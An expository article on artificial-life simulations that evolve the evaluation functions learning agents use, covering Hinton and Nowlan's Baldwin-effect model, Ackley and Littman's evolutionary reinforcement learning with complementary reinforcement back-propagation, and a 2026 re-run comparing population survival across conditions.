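# Artificial-life experiments that evolve evaluation functions for learning agents

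## Fitness, reward and the two time scales of adaptation

Artificial-life researchers study living processes by simulating them, often with populations of simple creatures that move, feed, breed and die inside a computer. Around 1990, several researchers simulated populations that evolved while each creature also learned during its own life. The best-known of these simulations is the one David Ackley and Michael Littman described in 1991. Its creatures inherit some starting behaviour and, separately, a fixed judgement of which situations are good, which guides their learning. Stefano Nolfi, Domenico Parisi and others ran related experiments. The work bears on the general question of whether a goal that evolves because it helps creatures survive and reproduce will keep helping them.

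Evolution and learning run at different speeds and change different things. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes evolution as selective reproduction in a varied population. Evolution acts on the genotype, the inherited instructions, and can only follow environmental changes slow enough to last for generations. Learning changes the phenotype of one individual, the body and behaviour that develop from those instructions. A bird species may evolve eyes suited to its usual food, but each bird must learn which hedge has berries this week, and its offspring do not inherit that knowledge.

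### Networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement

A small neural network usually controls the creature. Its inputs are numbers describing what the creature senses, such as the distance to food. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The units in the final layer stand for actions. In the artificial-life world of *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), for example, a creature can step in four directions or stay put, and it takes the action of the most active output unit. That network has 300 adjustable numbers, which determine how the creature behaves. Evolution can alter the weights a creature starts life with, and learning can alter them afterwards.

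For the evolutionary part, most researchers used some version of the genetic algorithm, which John Holland developed at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and 1970s. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the simple form in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The program starts with a population of random chromosomes (strings of genes), calculates the fitness of each, builds a new population from the fitter ones, and repeats. One common selection scheme gives each chromosome a number of offspring proportional to its fitness, and a cruder one discards the less fit half and copies the rest. Mutation then changes a few genes at random.

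Crossover mixes two parents. In a ten-gene example from Belew (1990), *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, crossover cuts the parents 1111111111 and 0000000000 after the second and sixth genes and swaps the middle pieces, producing the offspring 1100001111 and 0011110000. The algorithm needs only one fitness number for the whole string and no information about what any gene means.

Reinforcement learning takes place within a single lifetime. Risi and Miikkulainen (2026) characterise it in *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* as trial and error with rewards and punishments. After an action, the agent receives a number, and a learning rule adjusts its weights to make that action more likely in similar situations if the number was high and less likely if it was low. The rule works the same way whatever the number measures, so someone or something has to supply a sensible measure. In artificial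 intelligence an engineer does this, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, while in animals the source is ultimately evolution.

### Why a learner needs a stand-in for fitness

Fitness is how well an individual, or its genes, survives and reproduces, and biologists often define it as the expected number of offspring. A creature cannot learn directly from its own fitness because it has no access to that number while it lives. Selection works on a single value that sums up the individual's whole life, which doesn't show the individual which of its actions helped. The senses provide information all the time, but according to Nolfi and Floreano, this information reflects only very indirectly how well the creature is doing or how it should change.

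Turney makes the same point about real organisms in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*. No organism can have the goal of maximising its own fitness, because it is too hard to work out whether a given action contributes to fitness. Organisms instead have simpler goals, such as "seek sweet, fatty food". Whether such a goal is a reasonable substitute for maximising fitness depends on the environment.

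Suppose a creature's ancestors lived where sweet things were usually nourishing. Those that liked sweetness ate better and left more young, and the creature inherited their taste. Its evaluation function is the inherited rule that turns what it senses into one number for how good its situation is, and this number rises when the creature tastes something sweet. If it bites a red berry and the evaluation rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the increase of 0.5 can serve as the reward, which the artificial-life literature usually calls the reinforcement signal. The learning rule uses the reward to strengthen or weaken the last action, so the creature becomes more likely to bite red berries. Its fitness, however, depends on whether it lives and breeds. If a new shrub with sweet, poisonous berries spreads through the area, the evaluation and the reward stay as high as before while fitness falls. Learning lowers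 fitness further, because the creature gets better at finding the poison.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a reward function as aligned with evolution when maximising the reward also maximises fitness. Evolution pushes reward functions towards this alignment, but slowly. Meanwhile, the other creatures are also learning, which changes the environment and therefore which behaviours increase fitness.

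Networks can also evolve an internal stand-in for fitness when the designer has not built in a component for it. *Evolving Inborn Knowledge For Fast Adaptation in Dynamic POMDP Problems* (2020) used reward only to compute fitness and never fed it to the networks, which saw just a bright square where a reward lay. Some of the evolved networks still had neurons that fired when the square came into view. Others had no obvious neuron of that kind, so a separate internal signal seems to be one of several solutions.

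How fitness enters a simulation also affects how its results can be interpreted. With explicit fitness, the experimenter computes a score and uses it to choose parents, as in the standard genetic algorithm. With implicit fitness, there is no score. Creatures reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they run out or meet a predator, so traits that help them survive long enough to breed become more common. Mitchell and Forrest call the two kinds "exogenous" and "endogenous", and place Ackley and Littman's world in the second. The 2026 world with the 300-number networks also belongs there. In it, parents and children live side by side, and the grass regrows ever more slowly until every creature is dead. The experimenters counted the creatures born in each run only to describe the run, not to choose parents. A researcher can compare a creature's goals with a known formula under explicit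 fitness, but must infer from the survivors what selection was favouring under implicit fitness.

### Hinton and Nowlan's model

An earlier and simpler question was whether learning can help evolution at all, given that offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) answered it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* with a deliberately extreme case. Their creature has a neural network with 20 potential connections, and the network is useful only if all 20 are right. Only one of the $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible settings is correct, and a creature with 19 correct connections breeds no better than a creature with none. Plotted over all the settings, fitness is flat except for one spike, so selection cannot favor one incorrect setting over another.

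Each of the 20 genes has one of three values: 1 fixes the connection correctly, 0 fixes it incorrectly, and ? leaves it as a switch for the creature to set. "Learning" means setting all the switches at random, up to 1,000 times in a life, and stopping if the whole network is correct. Each guess is independent of the last, so this models learning very poorly, and Belew treats it as a lower bound on what a realistic learner could do.

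Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the remaining numbers. There are 1,000 creatures, whose genes start out as 1, 0 or ? with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A creature that succeeds on trial $i$ gets the fitness

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - i)}{1000}$$

so a creature with the right network from birth scores 20 and one that never finds it scores 1. A single 0 anywhere rules out success. By Belew's calculation about two creatures in the first thousand should hit on the answer.

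Now consider a creature with no 0s and $q$ question marks. Each guess succeeds with probability $1/2^q$. With ten question marks that is 1 in 1,024, and a thousand guesses will find the answer about 62% of the time. Harvey worked out the average fitness for every value of $q$:

| Learnable genes (the rest correct) | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 8 | 15.23 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
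| 12 | 3.14 |
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

Learning turns the spike into a slope that selection can climb. A creature with ten question marks leaves more than twice as many offspring as one with twelve, although neither has a working network at birth. Nolfi and Floreano picture this differently. In their account the spike keeps its shape, and each learner moves around the plain from the spot where it was born. Some learners reach the spike by chance, while a creature that cannot learn stays where it was born.

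Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, recounts that in the original run the 0s were gone by about generation 20 and the genes had settled at roughly 55% 1s and 45% question marks. Harvey's re-runs usually ended with far fewer question marks, between 5% and 20%, but some still remained. He attributed this to chance. The first successful creature typically appears between generations 5 and 15, and within ten more generations half or more of the gene pool descends from it, including its question marks. By then selection has very little effect, because fitness barely differs between zero and five question marks (see the table), so random fluctuation decides which of them stay.

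### The Baldwin effect

Hinton and Nowlan presented the model as a demonstration of the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, one of three people who proposed the idea in 1896. Learning alters the course of evolution even though what is learned is not inherited, and a behaviour that creatures at first had to learn may later become innate. On Turney's reading, the effect has two sides. Learning helps because it raises the fitness of genotypes that are only nearly right. But it also takes time and energy and risks a fatal mistake, as when an animal must learn by experiment to avoid snakes. In a stable world, selection therefore tends to replace the learned behaviour with an instinct.

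Ordinary selection produces this result, although it can look like Lamarck's inheritance of acquired characteristics. A creature in the model that sets a ? correctly still passes on a ?. The 1s spread because creatures that already have them finish guessing sooner.

The 1987 simulation showed less of this than many readers took from it. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, observe that the surviving question marks are evidence only for the first side, the unsurprising result that selection favoured the ability to learn. To test the second side, they ran the model until all 1,000 chromosomes were identical. The fully innate solution took over in about 17% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated one in ten million without it.

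That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the non-learning population also started with half its genes as question marks, which gave it no benefit. In *Phenotypic plasticity, the Baldwin effect, and the speeding up of evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2015) had already tried the more natural comparison, a population of the same size with only 1s and 0s in equal numbers. There too, the correct genotype took over about 17% of the time. With about 10,000 creatures, it was nearly certain to take over.

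Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that mating would break up a perfect genotype faster than it could spread. But Santos and colleagues calculated that when a perfect creature mates with a random one, the offspring is perfect about one time in 19. A perfect creature has a fitness of 20, so it leaves an average of 20/19 perfect offspring. This is slightly more than one, so its line grows.

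Learning was therefore not essential in this model, but it still helped at the original population size. Harvey's learning populations lost their 0s within a few dozen generations, after which practically any member could find the right network during its life, whereas about five in six of the non-learning populations never fixed the answer. The slope is also useful on less artificial problems. In *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026) ran evolutionary algorithms on two problems about graphs of 200 to 1,200 nodes. In the Baldwinian version, a quick local search improves each offspring and the algorithm scores the improved copy, but the unimproved original enters the population. This version beat plain evolution on all six sets of graphs for both problems, with plain evolution scoring up to 27% lower.

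### A goal that cannot be wrong

Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 model assumes that the creature can tell when its network is right, because it stops guessing at that point. This assumption bears directly on inherited goals. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that the organism has to "recognize" the good network, and that this ability must come before any Baldwin effect. Belew grants that it seems absurd for an animal to know when its own wiring is correct, but he finds it much less far-fetched that an animal might recognise when it has found a good thing.

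In the model, the experimenters provide the ability in perfect form, so a creature stops guessing at exactly the setting that selection favors. Nolfi and Floreano count among the model's main limitations that it doesn't distinguish the learning task from the evolutionary task, because the experimenter supervises both. The environment also never changes. Much of the later work kept similar simplifications. According to *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), most computer studies of the Baldwin effect still use plain bit strings and a fitness landscape that is static or changes slowly.

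A goal can go wrong only if it has its own genes, which can mutate and which selection acts on only through their results. Hinton and Nowlan's creatures have no such genes, so a case like the sweet, poisonous berry cannot arise.

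## How Ackley and Littman's agents inherit goals and learn from them

In the simulation that Ackley and Littman built a few years after Hinton and Nowlan's, the goal does have its own genes. Each agent inherits an evaluation function and its starting behaviour, and mutation can change either one. Both men worked at Bellcore, the research laboratory of the regional US telephone companies. Ackley presented the simulation at the second Artificial Life conference in Santa Fe in February 1990, and the full account, *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, was published in the conference volume in 1991. They named the method evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL), although other researchers have since used the name for methods that evolve only behaviours or the settings of a learning algorithm, not goals.

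The design gets around the problem that a creature cannot learn directly from its own fitness. Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990) quotes the abstract of the talk: "The signal for failure is death." Ackley told Kevin Kelly, for the book *Out of Control*, that he had been looking for the least informative teacher possible and had found it in death. In ERL, selection still happens entirely through death, but one of the things selected is a rule inside each agent that produces a new judgement at every step, and the agent can learn from those judgements.

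*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) reports that the original description of the simulation gives few numerical settings and no learning rates, code or formal description of the networks' inputs. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo published what they describe as the first fully specified, open-source version. They followed the rules of the 1991 design as closely as they could, but had to choose many of the numbers themselves.

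### The world

The world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells containing agents, carnivores, plants, trees and walls. Only the agents learn and evolve. Carnivores follow a fixed rule, chasing an agent if they see one nearby and otherwise wandering at random.

An agent's only action is to move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and the effect depends on what is there. It eats a plant by moving onto it and hurts itself by walking into a wall. If it moves onto an unoccupied tree, it climbs up. Carnivores cannot see it in the tree, but it cannot forage there, so a tree is useful only as a temporary refuge.

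Moving uses energy and food restores it. An agent dies when its energy runs out or when damage from carnivores and collisions uses up its health. An agent with enough energy reproduces by copying its genome with some mutations, and two agents near each other can also produce offspring by crossover. Fitness is implicit in which agents survive and reproduce. A run can end when the last agent dies.

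Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo attach these numbers to the rules:

| Rule | Setting in the 2026 version |
|---|---|
| Energy store | 0 to 100 |
| Cost of a move | 0.3 energy |
| Eating a plant | 100 energy |
| Eating meat from a corpse | 50 energy |
| Damage from a carnivore or a wall | 0.1 health, out of a maximum of 1 |
| Reproduction | needs 60 energy and costs 50 |
| Range of sight | 4 cells for agents, 6 for carnivores |
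| Mutation rate | 0.05 |

An agent with a full store can walk for 333 steps without eating. One plant fills the store from any level. A full store is enough for one offspring and leaves about 50 units, too few for a second. Carnivores see further than agents, so one may already be chasing an agent when the agent first notices it. With different settings, food could matter less and predators more, and selection would then favour different goals. If results from the 2026 version differ from those of 1991, the settings are therefore as likely a cause as anything in the algorithm.

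According to the 1990 abstract, successful individuals could live for 25,000 steps or more, and a lasting population could go through 300 generations before the simulation reached its limit of a million steps, or about 3,300 steps per generation. An agent therefore has thousands of opportunities to learn in a period too short for selection to change the population much.

Implicit fitness also makes it hard to tell which genes are good, even for the programmer. *Out of Control* recounts that Ackley noticed his evolved agents neglecting some resources and edited their genes by hand so that they would use them. The edited agents did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than the naturally evolved ones, and Ackley thought they would not last beyond 300 generations. The account is only an anecdote, with no figures or details of which genes he changed,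 but it is a reason not to assume that whatever helps one agent thrive will also help its descendants persist.

### What the genome contains

The genome codes for two neural networks. The evaluation network computes the evaluation function from the agent's inputs, and its inherited weights stay fixed for the agent's life. The action network turns the same inputs into a move. The genome sets only the action network's starting weights, which learning then changes. All agents' networks have the same layout and differ only in their weights.

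Mitchell and Forrest describe the inputs in the 1991 design as whatever is within the agent's visual range, its energy level and some other quantities. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo needed a more specific list and used 28 inputs. Each of the four directions has six inputs, one each for the nearest plant, tree, wall, carnivore, other agent and empty cell. The remaining four are the agent's health, its energy, whether it is in a tree, and a constant 1, which lets a network have a default tendency when nothing is in view. The list has no separate input for corpses, although agents can eat them.

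Each of the 24 directional numbers is a proximity. It is 0 if the agent sees nothing of that kind in that direction. Otherwise, for an object at distance $d$ and a range of sight $D$, it is

$$f(d) = 1 - 0.5\,\frac{d-1}{D-1}$$

With a range of four cells, a plant in the next cell gives 1.00, and plants two, three and four cells away give 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50.

Both networks have a single layer, meaning that the inputs connect straight to the outputs. With 28 inputs, the evaluation network needs 28 weights for its one output and the action network needs 56 for its two, so an agent in the 2026 version inherits 84 numbers. A third of them never change during its life. If the output unit uses the logistic function, which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, the evaluation at time $t$ is

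$$E_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i\,x_{i,t}\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the $x_{i,t}$ are the inputs and the $v_i$ are the inherited weights. A positive weight on plants amounts to "being near food is good", which is Mitchell and Forrest's example of an innate goal. A negative weight on carnivores amounts to a fear of them.

The single layer limits the goals that can evolve to fixed sets of likes and dislikes. Each input raises or lowers the sum by its own weight, whatever the other inputs are. An agent can therefore like or dislike trees, but it cannot like trees only when a carnivore is near. It also cannot be drawn to plants when hungry and indifferent to them when full, except to the small extent that the logistic curve flattens near its ends.

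Offspring in ERL do not inherit what a parent's action network has learned. Ackley and Littman chose to follow biology here, although a program can just as easily copy the learned weights. A learned habit can therefore become innate only through the Baldwin effect. In a separate project described in *Out of Control*, they let offspring inherit acquired improvements, in a population of about a million spread over 16,000 processors. On the complicated problems they tried, this Lamarckian version found solutions almost twice as good as those of the Darwinian version.

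### One time step

At every step of its life an agent goes through the same sequence, which Mitchell and Forrest set out in this order:

1. The agent senses its surroundings and its own condition, which gives the inputs $x_t$.
2. The evaluation network computes $E_t$ from them.
3. The agent subtracts the previous evaluation to get the reinforcement signal, $r_t = E_t - E_{t-1}$.
4. If $r_t$ is positive, the learning rule makes the previous move more likely in the situation where the agent made it. If $r_t$ is negative, the rule makes that move less likely.
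5. The action network, with its weights now slightly changed, picks the next move.

The agent learns from changes in its evaluation. An agent that stands beside a plant while nothing else changes gets a high evaluation but no reinforcement, because the evaluation isn't rising.

The rule also gives the last move all the credit or blame, regardless of what else happened in the meantime. In the 2026 version, carnivores move before agents do. An agent that rates nearby carnivores as bad can take a harmless step and be punished for it because a carnivore then came closer. Over thousands of steps, such accidents should mostly average out.

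Reproduction uses 50 units of energy, and energy is one of the inputs to the evaluation. If an agent inherits a positive weight on energy, which seems sensible, its evaluation drops when it reproduces, unless a meal in the same step makes up for the loss. The learning rule then punishes the move that came just before, even though reproduction is the event that matters most for fitness. Agents reproduce according to fixed rules once they have enough energy, so they can't learn to refuse, but they could in principle learn to avoid the kinds of moves that tend to precede reproduction.

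Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also define a constant reward for each step that an agent stays alive. This reward formalises the idea that living longer is better. It is easy to confuse with the reinforcement signal, but the agents do not learn from it. They learn only from differences between evaluations, whatever those evaluations favour.

### Complementary reinforcement back-propagation

The learning rule in step 4 is called complementary reinforcement back-propagation (CRBP). It is older than the simulation and comes from Ackley and Littman's 1989 paper *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning*.

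Back-propagation, the standard method for training neural networks, compares the network's output with a target output (the teaching input) and adjusts each weight to reduce the difference. An agent in ERL is not given a target. It has only a signal of whether its situation got better or worse after its last move, so CRBP constructs a target from that signal.

Each output unit of the action network produces a number $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The program treats this number as a probability and draws a random bit $o_j$, which is 1 with probability $s_j$ and 0 otherwise. Two bits are enough to name four moves. After a success, the target is the output that the network just produced, so $t_j = o_j$. After a failure, the target is the complement of that output, in which every bit is flipped, so $t_j = 1 - o_j$. From there it is ordinary back-propagation. For a network with a single layer, the error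 for each output and the change in each weight are

$$e_j = (t_j - s_j)\,s_j\,(1-s_j), \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,x_i\,e_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x_i$ is the input on that connection. Only the sign of the reinforcement signal matters here. A large improvement and a tiny one lead to the same target.

The target after a success is uncontroversial. After a failure the right output is unknown, and Ackley and Littman admit that any choice of target involves an assumption. They considered a more cautious rule that pushes the outputs away from what the network just did. It pushes each output in the same direction as the complement rule, but by a different amount. Suppose a unit with $s_j = 0.9$ produced a 1 and the agent was then punished. The difference that drives learning is $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$ under the cautious rule and $0 - 0.9 = -0.9$ under the complement rule. The complement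 rule therefore makes a much larger correction when the network was confident in its mistake.

The assumption affects which way a punished agent learns to move on a grid. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo number the directions of sight in the order north, east, west, south. If the output bits follow the same order, then north is 00, east is 01, west is 10 and south is 11, and the complement of each move is the opposite move. An agent punished for going north would become more likely to go south, even if the food was to the east.

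Kaelbling (1996), in *CRBP*, explains why such an agent doesn't flip back and forth forever between a move and its opposite. One training step changes the network only a little, and repeated failures bring the output probabilities closer to 0.5. This makes the agent's moves more random, so it tries more alternatives, and if one of them works, the rule starts to reinforce it.

One of the three refinements the 1989 paper adds is to stretch the probabilities. With the setting used in the paper's tests, a unit whose output is at least 0.75 always produces a 1, and a unit at 0.25 or below always produces a 0, so a network can become fully deterministic without extreme weights. Another is a lower learning rate for punishment, which was a tenth of the rate for reward in those tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo list a single learning rate of 0.05 for their agents.

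The third refinement is a loop. After each weight change, the network generates a new trial output for the same input, but the agent doesn't act on it. After a success, the program repeats the training until the network reproduces the successful output, and after a failure, until it produces a different one. In the 2026 version, this loop is called mental rehearsal and runs for at most 20 rounds. Surprising successes therefore get more training. If the agent had only a 10% chance of making the move that succeeded, the loop will usually run for several rounds, whereas a move it makes 95% of the time rarely needs more than one.

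Ackley and Littman wanted a network for this rather than a lookup table of situations and responses, because a network can generalise. In one of their 1989 tests, the correct output was all 1s if most of the $n$ inputs were 1s and all 0s otherwise. Learning time grew roughly as $4.2^n$ for a lookup table and $1.6^n$ for CRBP, and CRBP learned faster from about six inputs onwards. An agent with 28 inputs, many of which can take several values, will seldom be in exactly the same situation twice, so a table would be close to useless to it. A hidden layer helped CRBP on the majority test, but CRBP did better without one on a test where the network had to copy its input. The ERL agents' networks have no hidden layer.

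### A worked learning step

In an invented example, an agent can see two cells in each direction, so a plant has a proximity of 0.5 when it is two cells away and 1.0 when it is in the next cell. The agent's evaluation network has only one nonzero weight, a 2 on plants to the east, so its evaluation is $\sigma(2 \times \text{plant proximity})$. There is a plant two cells to the east. The action network outputs 0.4 and 0.6, so the chance of the move 01 (east) is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

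The agent happens to step east. Proximity rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the evaluation rises from $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ to $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. The reinforcement signal is $+0.15$, so the target is 01. The errors for the two outputs are $(0 - 0.4) \times 0.24 = -0.096$ and $(1 - 0.6) \times 0.24 = +0.096$. Since the input was 0.5 when the agent chose its move, a learning rate of 1 changes the two weights from the "plant to the east" input by $-0.048$ and $+0.048$.

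A second agent in the same spot has the same action network but an inherited evaluation weight of $-2$. It also steps east. Its evaluation falls, so the target is the complement, 10, and the learning rate is 0.1, the rate for punishment.

| | Evaluation weight +2 | Evaluation weight −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before the step | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Evaluation after the step | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Reinforcement signal | +0.15 | −0.15 |
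| Target output | 01 (east) | 10 (west) |
| Chance of going east next time in the same spot | 36.7% | 35.9% |

The table shows the effect of a single weight change, before any rehearsal. The difference is small, but an agent can repeat such steps thousands of times. The first agent learns to approach plants and the second learns to avoid them, although the plant would have nourished both equally. As with the sweet, poisonous berries, learning better makes the second agent fare worse. Only selection can correct the weight of $-2$, because agents that have it tend to die before they collect enough energy to reproduce.

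Even the first agent's goal has a flaw, which shows up one step later, when the agent moves onto the plant and eats it. If the plant disappears and no other is in sight to the east, proximity drops from 1.0 to 0. The evaluation then falls from 0.88 to 0.50, so the learning rule punishes the agent for eating.

How much harm this does depends on the learning rates. If the bite starts from the same two outputs, 0.4 and 0.6, with an input of 1.0, the errors have a size of 0.144. The learning rate for punishment is a tenth of the rate for reward, so each weight moves back by 0.0144. This is less than the 0.048 it gained on the approach, so the agent keeps learning to seek out plants. If the two rates were equal, the bite would move each weight back by 0.144, three times the gain, and an agent born liking plants would learn to avoid them.

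A second inherited weight can correct the goal. Suppose that the agent's energy, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.4 to 1.0 when it eats, and that its evaluation network has a weight of 4 on energy. The weighted sum is $2 + 1.6 = 3.6$ before the bite and $0 + 4 = 4$ afterwards. The evaluation therefore rises from 0.973 to 0.982, and the rule reinforces eating. With a weight of 3, the sum would fall from 3.2 to 3.0, and the rule would again punish eating. Whether a liking for food helps an agent thus depends on how strongly it also values being full. Selection has to find a workable balance between the two without acting on either weight directly.

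## Do populations with inherited goals survive longer?

Ackley and Littman tested their design by running simulations with parts of it removed. In the full version, agents both evolved and learned. Other populations only learned, only evolved, or did neither and kept fixed random networks. Agents in a fifth population moved at random. Ackley and Littman measured how long each population took to die out.

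Mitchell and Forrest report that, of three kinds of population, those that combined learning and evolution lasted longest. Populations with learning alone lasted almost as long, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner. The comparison uses roughly the average time to extinction over many separate runs.

An average of this kind can depend heavily on a few runs. If 99 populations die out after 1,000 steps and one reaches the simulation's limit of a million, the average is 10,990 steps. A strategy could therefore raise the average by helping a little in most runs or enormously in a few. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the 1991 paper for giving no measure of spread, confidence intervals or significance tests for this comparison. Without them, it is hard to know how much of the small gap between the top two conditions was luck.

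### The 2026 re-run

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo repeated the five conditions in their own version of the world, running 4,000 trials of each. They used the same random seeds in every condition, so each kind of agent faced the same starting layouts. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps, a cap they chose because of limited hardware.

| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Median survival (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
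|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed networks | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random walkers | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

Populations still alive at step 2,000 are censored, meaning that their full survival times are unknown. The table counts each of them as surviving 2,000 steps, so its means are restricted mean survival times: the average number of steps a population survives out of the first 2,000. The true means are higher, especially in conditions with many survivors.

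The analysis also uses survival curves, which plot the fraction of populations still alive at each step. A log-rank test compares two curves by calculating how many extinctions to expect in each group if both were equally at risk throughout. It then checks whether the actual counts differ from the expected ones by more than chance would explain.

With this many trials the means are precise, and their standard errors are only 5 to 8 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo don't test whether the combination differs from learning alone, but the difference is 61 steps, and their standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40 to 81. So evolution does improve on learning alone in this world, but only by about 6%.

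The re-run therefore reproduces the 1991 order of the three conditions that Mitchell and Forrest rank. It also reproduces the rough spacing, since learning alone is 61 steps behind the combination and evolution alone is another 178 steps behind that. (In describing their survival curves, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo place the learning-only networks among the worst performers, but this conflicts with their own tables.)

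### Why evolution alone came last

Evolution alone did worse than no adaptation. Populations in the evolution-only condition survived 27 fewer steps than the random walkers and 69 fewer than the fixed networks, and both gaps are well outside the margin of error. Selection should not make a population worse at surviving, so something else in that condition must have shortened its survival.

Mutation is the obvious explanation for the gap. Most random changes to a working network are harmful, and selection needs time to remove them. But whether this explanation holds depends on what newborns in the fixed-network condition receive, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not specify beyond "no learning and no evolution". If newborns get exact copies of a parent's network, the better founding networks will still spread, because agents that have them produce more offspring. The "fixed" populations would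 then have selection without mutation, and the comparison would mostly measure the damage from mutation. If newborns get new random networks, the result is harder to explain.

Details of a control condition can change a conclusion. Wu, Li and Yu (2026), in *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, studied simulated creatures that pass part of what they have learned to their offspring. To check that the content of the learning mattered, they replaced it with random changes of the same size. All 20 populations with real learning came to fill their world, compared with 2 of 20 and 0 of 20 under two simple kinds of random change. But about a quarter of the simple random changes, measured by squared size, applied to situations that a creature could never be in. When Wu and colleagues limited each random change to the situations that the parent's learning had affected, 18 of 20 populations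 filled their world, though populations with real learning did so about three times faster.

### The rule-based agents

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo were mainly interested in agents controlled by a short list of soft if-then rules instead of a neural network. With learning and evolution, populations of these agents lasted 1,277 steps on average, about 202 more than the neural version, and 22.6% of the populations reached the cap. With learning alone they lasted 1,149 steps, still longer than neural populations with both learning and evolution. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the form of the controller can matter more than adding evolution.

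The comparison changes more than the controller, though. The rule-based agents also have a rule-based evaluation function, and their learning rule has no complement targets. After a failure, it only makes the chosen move less likely. A list of two rules can also express some goals that a single-layer network can't, such as liking trees only when a carnivore is near. So the extra 202 steps could come from better goals, better learning or better behaviour at birth. The experiment also had no condition with fixed rule lists, which would have shown how well these agents do before any adaptation.

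### Learning from a goal that selection has not refined

It is odd that learning alone did so well, because agents in a learning-only population still need an evaluation function to learn from. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define the condition only as lifetime learning with "no evolutionary inheritance", and Mitchell and Forrest describe the 1991 version as learning without evolution. Neither account says where the evaluation weights came from. They were presumably random. If they were set by hand to favour food, learning alone would have had a large, hidden advantage. The 2026 code is public, so readers can check how that version set the weights.

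If the weights were random, about half of the agents would dislike any given useful thing, such as plants, and learn to avoid it, while the rest would learn to approach it. It isn't clear why the population should gain from this.

One possibility is that learning helps regardless of the goal, for instance by stopping agents from repeating the same useless move. The learning rule does have a tendency of this kind. Suppose the reinforcement signal is pure noise, positive half the time. An output unit that produces a 1 with probability $s$ then has, on average, the target

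$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

because a failure flips the target. Learning from noise therefore pulls every output towards a coin toss, and the agent gradually turns into a random walker. But random walkers lasted only 864 steps, fewer than the fixed networks. This tendency should have made the learning-only populations worse than the fixed networks, and instead they lasted 109 steps longer. Their goals, random or not, must have carried some useful information.

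A better explanation is that the experiment measures how long a population's last survivors live, so the longest-lived agents matter more than the average one. Suppose that each of twenty agents would live for 500 steps without learning. Learning lengthens the lives of the ten with helpful goals to 800 steps and shortens the others to 200. The average lifespan is still 500, but the population now lasts 800 steps. The agents with helpful goals also eat more and so have more offspring. In a learning-only population, these offspring do not inherit the goal, but each gets a new random one that may also be helpful.

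Good random goals need not be very rare. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, one random goal in 16 favours plants in all four directions, and one in 32 also favours having energy. Some of these goals will still fail because the weights on plants and energy are out of balance, but a goal that favours plants in only two or three directions may be good enough.

If this explanation is right, learning should make little difference to most populations and a large difference to a lucky few, and the 2026 results are consistent with this. Compared with fixed networks, learning alone raises median survival by only 6%, from 799 to 844 steps, but it multiplies the share of populations that reach the cap by 2.6. If learning had lengthened every run by 6%, that share would have risen from 3.3% to only about 4%, assuming populations die out at a steady rate after the median.

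The same pattern could also arise because learning takes time, so only populations that have already lasted a while benefit from it. Gastaldo, Carucci and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *A Methodological Exploration of Rule-Based and MLP-Based Agents in Agent-Based Modeling*, which used a smaller foraging world of 15 by 15 cells. Learning improved networks that started with random weights, but only in the more favourable of five environments, where agents lived long enough to learn. In the others, agents starved before learning could help them much, even though every agent learned from the same sensible reward, which the experimenters had designed around energy and reproduction. Both explanations may be partly true of the 2026 results, and the published figures are not enough to separate them.

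The success of learning alone is weak evidence for inherited goals. It suggests that having some goal to learn from helps when a population contains many different goals. The value of inheriting a goal that selection has improved can only appear in the further 61 steps gained by combining learning with evolution.

### How much can evolve in 2,000 steps

Those 61 steps may understate what evolution can do, because the trials were short. A single successful individual in the original world could live twelve times as long as the longest trial, and the 2026 cap is 0.2% of the original limit.

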